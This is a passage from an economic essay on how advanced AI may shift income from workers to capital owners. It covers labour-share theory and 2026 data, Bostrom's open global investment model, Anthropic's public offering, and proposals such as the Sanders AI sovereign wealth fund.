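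In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) disputes both the forecast and the tax. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1 and raise the capital share, but a share of 70 or 80 per cent is very different from 100. For the share to reach 100 per cent, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep accumulating forever. The second requires that investors always find another machine worth buying, however many already exist.

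Investors want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting, and they must also recover what the machine loses in value. AI hardware loses value fast because newer chips soon make it obsolete. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value in a year, it must earn about 33 per cent of that value to satisfy investors.

In the example above with elasticity 2, suppose one unit of capital costs as much as a worker produces in the first year. A unit earns 40 per cent a year at the start, and its return falls towards 16 per cent as capital accumulates. If investors require a 33 per cent return, they stop when capital has roughly doubled, and capital's share of income settles at 48 per cent. If they require 20 per cent, the share settles at 80 per cent. The share approaches 100 per cent only if they accept a return below 16 per cent.

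Obsolescence is a weaker limit than this suggests. Chips become obsolete when newer ones do more computing for the same money, so an investor who loses 30 per cent on old chips can also buy more computing with each new dollar. Still, Albrecht is right that a high elasticity alone doesn't determine the final capital share.

Albrecht's argument about the tax is more damaging. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to a tax by building fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to compensate. With fewer machines, workers produce and earn less. Suppose investors need 20 per cent and the elasticity is 2. A 20 per cent tax on capital income then reduces capital per worker from 36 units to 7 and the wage from 180 to 100. The tax raises only 36 per worker, so workers end up with 136 even if they receive all of it.

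At an elasticity of 0.5, the same tax lowers the wage from 86 to 78 and raises 7 in revenue, so workers who receive the revenue end up with 85, almost as much as before. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more a capital tax costs them. Making the tax worldwide doesn't prevent this loss, because savers can still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

Albrecht's result depends on savers demanding the same after-tax return. On Patel's podcast, Trammell described very rich people who seem to keep accumulating wealth however much they have. If they would save nearly as much for a lower return, more of the tax would fall on them. The result also matters less to people who have already lost their wages. It is still a good reason not to introduce a heavy capital tax while most people live on their pay, and a reason to prefer taxes on rent or consumption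 in the meantime.

### Work after AGI

Albrecht thinks an economy with no labour share is possible only under very particular assumptions. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, derives that outcome from two fairly general assumptions in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The first is that computers can do every kind of work if given enough computing power, or compute, with robots doing the physical part. The second is that the supply of compute grows without limit.

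Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which probably includes energy production, science and delivering goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Since the number of people is fixed, any bottleneck work done only by people would eventually limit growth. The economy therefore ends up using compute for all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

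When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and computers simply add up, as perfect substitutes do. Labour's share is H/(Q + H). If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income, and if Q is 99 times H, they receive 1 per cent. With supplementary work, labour's share is at most this fraction.

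Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all computers. If all computing doubled every six months, the pace that Growiec and colleagues cite for the computing power behind the leading AI models, computers would match the brains in roughly 8 to 12 years. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, but even a thousandfold error would change the date by only five years.

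Wages stay above zero in this model. If replacing a translator would take $40,000 worth of compute a year, the translator can earn up to $40,000. But the wage stays there even if the economy grows tenfold, because anyone who asks for more would cost more than the compute. Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to.

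But people in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails for wages when such resources are scarce, though wages and the income from those resources would still rise combined. Most workers would benefit from that increase only if they owned some of the land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise further doubts. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers would be moving from partial automation to full, and may lose from that. Some work, such as professional sport, has value because a human does it. And compute may not keep growing, because chips are improving more slowly than before. Their example of a domain where progress needs vast amounts of compute was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI had scored 16 per cent and people averaged 62. That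 example is out of date, because newer AI systems have scored far above 16 per cent.

Other replies consider essential work that only people can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy in which one essential physical task can't be automated. If such work has a weight of 0.3 in a production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1, labour keeps 30 per cent of income however much compute there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking what AI systems produce as a lasting human job, because unchecked output may look useful while doing damage. The first argument fails if robots, however clumsy they may be now, become able to do the physical task, even at great expense. The second fails if AI systems become better than people at checking other AI systems.

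If no such bottleneck remains, shares in an AI laboratory may still not be the right asset to own. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, software spreads across all the available hardware almost at once, so chips and robots become the scarce input. AI software's share of income may rise sharply for a while, but it then falls towards zero, while physical capital's share approaches 100 per cent.

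### Paying for people

Many economists think human work will survive because customers want people to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes in it teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. He cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

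Farming shows how a whole economy could shift in this way. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because food became cheap and people spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changes in relative prices, explain over 75 per cent of such shifts. Rich households already devote a larger share of their spending to the relational sector. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education.

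In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 per cent in value when there was only one copy instead of many, while AI-generated prints gained 21 per cent. This is decent evidence that people value human origin in art, but weaker evidence that they would pay extra for a human radiologist.

Imas and Trammell disagree less than it first seems, since Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and denies only that it will reach zero. On Patel's podcast, Trammell asked what a medieval Mongolian would have predicted about automation. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, the Mongolian might have expected people to tire of these and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented aeroplanes and antibiotics, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects new goods to keep attracting spending in the same way, but allows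 that they might not, since people may tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can invent new ones.

The history of computing partly supports each side. The number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, which fits Imas's view. But Patel pointed out that an H100, an older AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, which suggests that better AI is creating new uses for chips faster than chipmakers can add supply.

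Patel also noted that baristas and therapists would spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, but machines would not buy their services in return. Money would keep leaving the human economy unless owners of capital kept spending it there. So the relational sector could preserve plenty of jobs and still leave people who own nothing dependent on the tastes of the wealthy, uncomfortably like the footmen and kitchen maids Meade pictured in 1964.

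### What the figures for late 2026 show

Labour received 53.0 per cent of output in the American nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (The 52.8 per cent first published for the previous quarter must therefore have been revised up.) Over the year, hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 per cent, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. Income is moving in the direction that Trammell and Patel predict.

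It is much harder to show that AI is the cause. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.1 per cent since 1947.

Prices seem to explain more of the recent fall. In the year to the second quarter, the prices of what American businesses produce rose by 4.7 per cent and their labour cost per unit rose by 1.4 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Profits per unit at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8 per cent. Companies can raise prices faster than their labour costs rise without using AI.

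Estimates of the labour share are also uncertain. The Bureau can't observe what self-employed people earn from their work, so it assumes they make as much per hour as employees in the same sector. On Patel's podcast, Imas mentioned research finding that, with consistent accounting, the American labour share has never fallen.

There is even less sign of AI's effect in employment. The Tribune reported that employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026, about 330,000 more than in August, and that layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. Earlier in the year, Imas said you "really have to squint" to see any effect of AI on jobs across the economy. The possible exception was junior software developers, whose employment was still growing but was a little below its previous trend.

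We can't infer much about full automation from any of this. The 2,419 estimates of elasticity describe machines that needed people to run them, so they don't show how easily an AI system that needs nobody could replace a worker. Good wages now aren't evidence that workers' incomes are safe, either. In Restrepo's model, when progress depends on better algorithms, workers doing the last tasks that machines can't may earn a large premium that disappears all at once when machines become able to do those tasks too.

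Measuring the capital share across a product's whole supply chain might give earlier warning that income is moving from workers to owners of capital. Trammell puts this share at around 50 per cent for American computers and electronics, counting the pay of the people who made the parts and the machines, and it has been very stable. The share would be close to 100 per cent for a product that needed no human work at any stage, but Trammell knows of no such product yet.

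## Financing AI companies by selling shares to investors worldwide

If AI moves income from workers to owners, people could protect themselves by becoming owners first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds partly on this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). The paper proposes that companies raise the money to build AGI by selling shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, under rules set by the companies' home government. Bostrom regards present arrangements as a rough version of this model. He offers it as an option to compare with others, without much confidence that it is the best.

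### How the model would work

The model has five elements. Companies sell shares to investors from many countries. Governments reduce the risk of expropriation, the seizure of a company or its profits from its owners. The companies strengthen their own governance, for example with boards that meet more often and have the means to check on managers. The home government sets the rules for responsible AI development and may form a partnership with the companies. Finally, countries make whatever international agreements they can.

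In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American company called AGI Corp takes the lead. Governments that want it to win could give it subsidies and tax breaks and make it harder for competitors to get advanced chips. AGI Corp could also buy those competitors if the US government agreed not to enforce antitrust law. In the version with many companies, governments do none of this, and the companies compete much as they do now.

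Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. A single company with a big lead could pause to test a dangerous system, while a company with close rivals might lose its place to a less careful one if it paused. Competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, but it would make the shares worth less, because customers would get much of what a monopolist would have kept as profit. People who hope to live on dividends would therefore gain most from a monopoly. Investors who don't know which company will win can buy shares in each.

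AGI Corp might issue three classes of share, all with a right to profits. A Class A share would carry one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000, although Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration. Anyone could buy Class A. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive Class C. Suppose there are 900 million Class A shares, 99 million Class B and 1 million Class C, and each earns the same profit. Class C holders would receive 0.1 per cent of the profits but hold about 35 per cent of the votes.

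Even strategic rivals of the United States could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent of the company per country. With the numbers above, a country outside the framework that bought 20 per cent in Class A shares would have about 7 per cent of the votes. China, for example, could in principle receive a fifth of AGI Corp's profits but have little say in the company's decisions.

To reassure investors, the US government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally it would write these promises into laws and treaties. The company could also keep some of its data centres abroad, where another government could seize them if the US broke its promises.

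Bostrom even suggests a remote kill switch. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which run only while messages from at least four countries keep arriving. No country could stop the machines alone, but any six could by withholding their messages. An American government seems very unlikely to accept this once it considers the data centres vital to national defence.

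### Why Bostrom relies on property law

Bostrom's first argument for the model is that property law already exists and investors trust it. A later version of the paper compares property law with international agreements. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain that the two countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy afterwards, but in 1946 Congress cut its allies off from the technology they had helped develop. A ratified treaty is a firmer promise, but Congress can override it with a later law, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation.

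This protection has limits, some of which Bostrom points out. In 1935 the Supreme Court let the government cancel contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War. Compensation can also be very slow. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court awarded them $100 million in 1980. Bostrom uses this as an example of a broken treaty, but the Court ruled that it was an illegal taking of property, so it also shows the weakness of property law. A tax isn't normally a taking, so the model needs a separate promise about taxes.

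Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. A senator or a minister in Beijing who held AI shares would have something to lose from nationalisation. Multinationals already do this when they build in countries with unreliable courts, by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. Bostrom hopes that foreign rivals with a share of the profits would feel less need to race or sabotage, but concedes that this is "certainly not enough" at present to make them give up their own projects.

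Finally, the model would be quicker to set up than the usual alternatives, which are a national project like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a consortium of states like Intelsat, which built a global satellite network from the 1960s. Algon (2025) estimates in *Open Global Investment* that it would take months to set up and each of the others would take years. Governments wouldn't have to find the money, because private investors and existing pension funds could supply it. The people who run AI companies would also prefer it to nationalisation. These advantages matter much more if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty years away, because governments would then have time to negotiate something better.

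### The inequality comparison

Bostrom argues that, from a global point of view, a project owned by shareholders would be fairer than one owned by a democratic government, because ownership would be less unequal. The Gini coefficient of global wealth is about 0.89. Because shares are more concentrated than other wealth, Bostrom guesses that the figure for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. For an American national project it is about 0.96, assuming all Americans own equal parts and everyone else owns nothing.

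The figure of 0.96 is a Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two people's holdings divided by twice the mean holding. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a representative group of 1,000 people includes 42 Americans. If those 42 own equal shares of a project worth $1,000 and the rest own nothing, each American owns about $23.81. If we pick two people at random, the chance that exactly one is American is about 8 per cent, and the gap between their holdings is then $23.81. Otherwise the gap is zero, so the average gap is about $1.92. Dividing this by twice the mean holding of $1 gives 0.958. In general, if a fraction p of people own everything in equal parts, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p.

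The estimated Gini for world stock ownership looks too low. Trammell and Patel put it above 0.9 for the United States alone, and the world is surely more unequal, since many countries have few shareholders. If a fraction q of humanity had the American pattern of share ownership, with a Gini of 0.9, and everyone else owned nothing, the world Gini would be 1 − 0.1q, which is 0.95 if q is a half and 0.975 if q is a quarter. Share ownership would be more equal than the national project only if q were above 42 per cent, so Bostrom's model might well be no better on this measure.

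Bostrom adds that governments in many countries would tax the shareholders' profits and spend the money on their citizens, which would spread the gains further. But a US government that owned AGI could also share some of the profits with foreigners, and the 0.96 figure assumes it shares none. Bostrom rightly calls it optimistic, though, to assume that all Americans would have equal stakes in a national project.

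The Gini coefficient can be badly misleading as a measure of influence, which Bostrom also uses it for. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If everyone else on Earth shared the remaining votes equally, the Gini coefficient for votes would be only about 0.5, lower than South Africa's for incomes, but the founders would still win every vote. The US government would also keep much of its influence under either arrangement, because it could still forbid AGI Corp to release a product. Algon lists the host government and the heads of the AI companies, but not the shareholders, as the people who would control the project.

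### Anthropic's public offering

When Bostrom wrote the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI were both private and could raise enough money from private investors. Going public would have meant disclosing more to competitors and facing activist shareholders, and might have meant explaining odd decisions to Wall Street. Bostrom imagines a company telling analysts it had given up billions of dollars in profit because there was a 40 per cent chance that its AI models were conscious.

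In November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI lab to sell shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* that the company and its co-founders raised $93.5 billion, more than any previous public offering. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

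The public offering covered only about 6 per cent of the company, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. Small investors asked for at least $115 billion of shares and received about 15 per cent of the shares on offer, or roughly 1 per cent of the company. More than half of the institutional investors that placed orders got nothing, and the allocations strongly favoured Americans.

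OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but doesn't plan to go public before 2027. Until then, small investors can own part of it only through shares in its corporate backers, such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

| | Bostrom's one-company example | Anthropic's offering |
|---|---|---|
| **Small investors** | Anyone in the world who can afford a share | Mainly Americans, with some in Europe, Japan and Australia |
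| **Rival powers** | Welcome, up to perhaps 20 per cent per country | Banks turned away buyers from mainland China and Hong Kong |
| **Votes** | Several classes, ideally with wide ownership of each | Founders have a majority, and a trust chooses most of the board |
| **Protection from seizure** | Special pledges, treaties and data centres abroad | Mostly ordinary property law |
| **Competitors** | Governments may hold them back | OpenAI, Google and others compete freely |

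The offering departed most clearly from the model in its treatment of Chinese investors. According to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, banks refused these investors' orders or told them they were unlikely to receive shares, partly because of American rules on the arms trade. Nayar's *Anthropic IPO Reportedly Closed To China, Hong Kong Buyers, Mirroring SpaceX Playbook* notes that Anthropic didn't spell out this restriction in its prospectus. The family office of one Chinese technology founder tried to get around the restriction with a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

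The exclusion may apply only to the offering. Chinese investors were also shut out of SpaceX's offering in June but could buy the shares once trading began. However, investors who wait can pay more. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, and closed the day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*.

Anthropic separates income from control more sharply than Bostrom's example does. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, one special share gives the founders a majority of votes and another lets an independent trust elect most of the board, but neither carries a right to profits. Public investors hold Class A shares, which entitle them to profits and votes, but they can never outvote the founders. The trust is an example of the stronger governance that Bostrom wants. Its trustees are supposed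 to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. They can remove most of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves.

### Buying claims from countries without AI companies

One objection to the model is that poor people can't afford shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, a national project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf.

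Some public bodies have already invested in AI companies for their own people. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority and Ontario's pension plan for teachers all invested in Anthropic in September 2025, when it was worth $183 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, 2025). Anthropic's value has since risen about eightfold, although later share sales have diluted these investors' stakes. But Singapore, Qatar and Ontario already had plenty of money to invest.

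Suppose a country of 50 million people wants 1 per cent of Anthropic. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake costs $15 billion, or $300 a person. Now suppose Anthropic one day pays out $1 trillion a year in dividends, more than 12 times its annual rate of revenue in October 2026. If the country's stake hasn't been diluted, each person would receive $200 a year. This would be an excellent return on $300, but not enough for most people to live on.

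The country would also be paying for growth that investors already expect. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At that rate, it would take about 470 years to earn $1.5 trillion. Investors who buy shares at the market price swap other assets for a claim of equal value, so the sale doesn't transfer wealth to them. The claim pays more if AI does better than the market expects, which is useful insurance for a country whose exports depend on cheap labour. A country with no savings would have to borrow to buy the shares, and would still owe the money if AI did worse than expected.

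Individuals have fewer choices than governments. Anthropic sold about $3 billion of shares in Japan, $1.1 billion to small investors in Britain and continental Europe, and $110 million in Australia. Gestión reports that the offer to small investors covered only a few countries in the Asia-Pacific region. Small savers elsewhere in Asia had to wait until trading began, and then needed a broker or a fund that deals in American shares. They could also buy shares in suppliers to the AI industry, such as chipmakers, but competition might shift profits to another part of the industry.

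The US government would also tax the profits before foreign shareholders received their share. If it took 30 per cent, a foreign fund with 1 per cent of the shares would receive at most 0.7 per cent of the pre-tax profits. All 50 million people in the example would in effect be helping to pay for American public services. Bostrom acknowledges that this gives other countries a reason to prefer a jointly owned project.

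Intelsat is the usual model for such a project. Its member countries were shareholders who earned a financial return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the satellites. Forethought's *Article Series*, an overview of work by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats Intelsat as proof that states can build a strategically important technology together. An Intelsat for AGI might exempt members' profits from American tax and would give their governments a more direct voice. But members would have to supply the capital, so poor countries would still need someone to pay for their shares. The United States would also have to give up part of an industry it dominates, which makes the project much less likely to happen soon.

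### Rewards for early investors, and faster development

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objects that this financing model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for endangering everyone else. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, partly to avoid encouraging people to start new AI labs. The company is now worth about 1,500 times as much. Mint reports estimates that the seven co-founders each own about $20 billion of shares and that ICONIQ Capital, an early investor, owns about $30 billion.

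Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, which don't generally link financial rewards to how much risk someone creates for humanity. He says there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Moral praise and blame may be a better response. Governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion, but rates close to 100 per cent would break the promise to investors.

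This is a fair defence of leaving existing property alone. It is a weaker defence of the model, which would give AI investors new promises that other investors don't have. Those promises could also get in the way of other public claims on AI output. Korinek and Lockwood think that taxes on identifiable rent could approach 100 per cent without discouraging investment, but a shareholder who had relied on a pledge of no confiscatory taxes would reasonably call that a breach. (Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so the public may get some of their gains anyway.)

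Several readers of the paper worry more about what shareholders would want. One points to tobacco and fossil fuels, where the pursuit of profit led companies to act against the public interest. Bostrom answers that government officials also misuse their positions, and that governments could regulate AI companies or forbid their most harmful activities. A company could also register as a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other people's interests against shareholders' profits. Anthropic has done so, and warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities as a result. But this legal form only gives directors more freedom to put safety first, and a board under pressure from competitors could choose not to use it.

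Letting investors worldwide buy shares in AI companies could also speed up AI development, because the companies could raise more money on better terms. One reader suggests that governments buy only existing shares from other investors, since this gives the company no new money. In Anthropic's offering, the company sold about 956 million new shares for about $79 billion, which it can spend on computing power, and its founders sold about 24 million of their own shares for about $2 billion. These figures exclude the extra shares that the banks sold to meet demand.

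The suggestion would help only partly, because if many governments bought existing shares, the price would probably rise, and the company could then raise the same amount by issuing fewer new ones. Bostrom concedes that anyone who wants to stop AGI should not favour this model, and says the paper takes no position on whether building AGI is desirable.

### If the host government breaks its promises

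Another reader argues that no foreign government would trust American guarantees under President Trump. Bostrom calls this an overstatement, since investors around the world still buy American assets and the interest rate on 30-year US government bonds isn't especially high by historical standards. But the United States has a reason to pay its bondholders because it will want to borrow again, whereas a government that controlled AGI might no longer need foreigners' money.

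In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). This is some evidence that American courts will protect an AI company from its own government. But the stakes were much lower than they would be if the government thought the company was about to build a system that could defeat any army.

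Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a case of that kind, in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government. If a company ran the project, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold that power, and corporate law was not designed to restrain rulers. The note predicts that the national government would anticipate this and hastily take over the project without involving other countries. It therefore favors having a coalition of democratic governments run the project from the start, at least if this scenario is likely enough to plan for.

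Bostrom intends open global investment mainly for the period before superintelligence. He thinks a private company would be a useful check during that period because both the company and the government would have to approve anything dangerous. This check works only while the government needs the company's consent. If the government seized the company, foreign shareholders would have a claim for compensation in that same country's courts.

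## Giving the public shares in AI companies

Selling shares around the world does little for people who have no money to invest. Several American proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies at no charge. The stakes range from a voluntary 5 per cent of each leading company to a compulsory 50 per cent. The proposals also differ on whether a national fund or individual citizens would own the shares.

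### How a government could get the shares

The simplest way is for companies to **donate** shares. This needs no new tax, but the companies decide how much to give.

A government can also buy shares at the market price. Public pension plans already do this, and in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected some of the biggest to profit long before any national fund existed. But buying at full price doesn't transfer any wealth to the public.

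Governments sometimes ask for shares as a condition of state support. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9 per cent stake. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, the money came from grants and other support that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The paper gain of $27 billion is about $80 for each American, but none of it has been paid out to them. This method works only with companies that want help. Nvidia has received no comparable grants, so the government has nothing to convert into shares.

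Finally, a government can impose a **tax that companies pay in newly issued shares**. The company needs no cash or valuation to pay it, because the tax is a fraction of the shares rather than a sum of money. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that under a 50 per cent tax, a company with 100 shares must issue another 100 to the government, since 50 new shares would be only a third of the enlarged total. In general, a stake of s requires s/(1 − s) new shares for every existing one.

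Suppose a company has 950 shares worth $1 million each, and its founder owns 190 of them.

| | Before | Gives the public 5% | Pays a 50% levy | Sells the public 50% at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares for the public | 0 | 50 | 950 | 950 |
| Total shares | 950 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Founder's fraction | 20% | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Value of the company | $950m | $950m | $950m | $1,900m |
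| Value of the founder's shares | $190m | $180.5m | $95m | $190m |

The levy and the sale dilute the founder equally, but the sale costs the founder nothing, because the company receives $950 million in cash for the new shares. Dilution makes existing owners poorer only when the new shares go out for less than they are worth. (The table assumes that investors think no worse of the company afterwards, which is doubtful if the government has just taken half of it.)

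A national fund could hold the shares and pay out some of the income, like Meade's social dividend. Dividing the shares among individual accounts would be closer to his property-owning democracy.

### From Altman's equity fund to the Sanders bill

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value a year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5 per cent of its value, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal yearly payment of dollars and shares. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both values would roughly double within a decade, less some loss caused by the tax, and calculated that each of 250 million adults would then get about $13,500 a year.

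The plan covered all large companies, so it didn't require a definition of an AI company. It would also have diluted owners gradually: if a company hands over 2.5 per cent of its shares every year, the original owners still have 78 per cent after ten years and half after about 27. Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, although they could spend each year's payment however they liked.

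The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax on companies that own generative AI, again payable in shares. They point out that new technology companies often lose money for years, as Amazon and Uber did, so a tax on profits collects nothing until a company dominates its market. A tax in shares takes effect at once. It can also reach tax-exempt organisations and the profits a company makes abroad. There is some precedent for paying debts in shares, since the facial-recognition company Clearview AI settled a class action by giving the people it had injured a 23 per cent stake.

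OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a paper on industrial policy, which suggested a nationally managed public wealth fund that AI companies would help start with contributions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt the technology, and would pay the returns directly to citizens. It would therefore depend less on the success of a few AI laboratories than a fund that held only their shares. The paper did not specify who would supply the rest of the money.

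In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a more specific version, in which each leading AI company would give 5 per cent of its shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). It is not clear how firm this offer was. The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, cites a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any such plan.

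Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would give the public a stake ten times as large. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. When a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would owe the Treasury a matching number, to keep the public's share at half. Sanders justifies the levy by arguing that AI companies built their products from everyone's writing.

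AI companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within 90 days, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That seems far too short for a company like Google, which uses AI in almost everything it sells. A commission of seven presidential appointees would manage the fund and vote its shares.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less its running costs, on payments to the public or on things like health care, education and housing. The bill lets Congress decide how to divide the money, so Americans would have no enforceable right to a payment of any particular size, even though the fund itself would have a claim on AI output.

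### What the funds would pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund at $7 trillion and the first payment at more than $1,000 a person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives the wrong period, since the payment would be yearly.)

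A fund limited to the best-known AI developers would pay far less. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), and Anthropic closed its first day of trading in November at about $1.75 trillion. The last row of the table shows a fund that could pay everybody $60,000 a year, roughly what the median full-time American employee earns.

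| Public stake | Value of the stake | Value per person | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $257 | $13 |
| 50% of both | $1.3 trillion | $3,820 | $190 |
| Sanders's estimate for all AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| Enough to replace a median wage | $408 trillion | $1.2 million | $60,000 |

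A 5 per cent gift from OpenAI would give each American $125 once, or perhaps a few dollars a year. By comparison, Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* reports that about 5,300 founders and employees of Anthropic hold an estimated $433 billion between them, an average of $82 million each.

If the bus driver and the payroll clerk lost their combined wages of $90,000 a year, they and their child would receive about $3,090 a year from Sanders's fund. The fund would have to be 29 times as large to replace those wages, which would take about 18 years if its value grew by 20 per cent a year after inflation and payouts. Paying everybody the median wage would cost $20 trillion a year, about two thirds of what the American economy now produces. No fund could pay this today, but supporters are describing an economy that AI has made much larger, where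 the shares would also be worth much more. Until then, the payment would only supplement wages.

Even the $1,030 is doubtful, because the fund couldn't sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion. Anthropic's part of this would be about $87.5 billion a year, but its adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion.

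Cameron notes that technology companies usually reinvest their profits, so a 5 per cent dividend is about ten times what they usually pay. With a 0.5 per cent dividend, each person would get $103 a year. If the fund could sell 5 per cent of its holdings every year, it could make the full payment, but in 14 years it would lose half its shares and half the votes Sanders wants the public to have.

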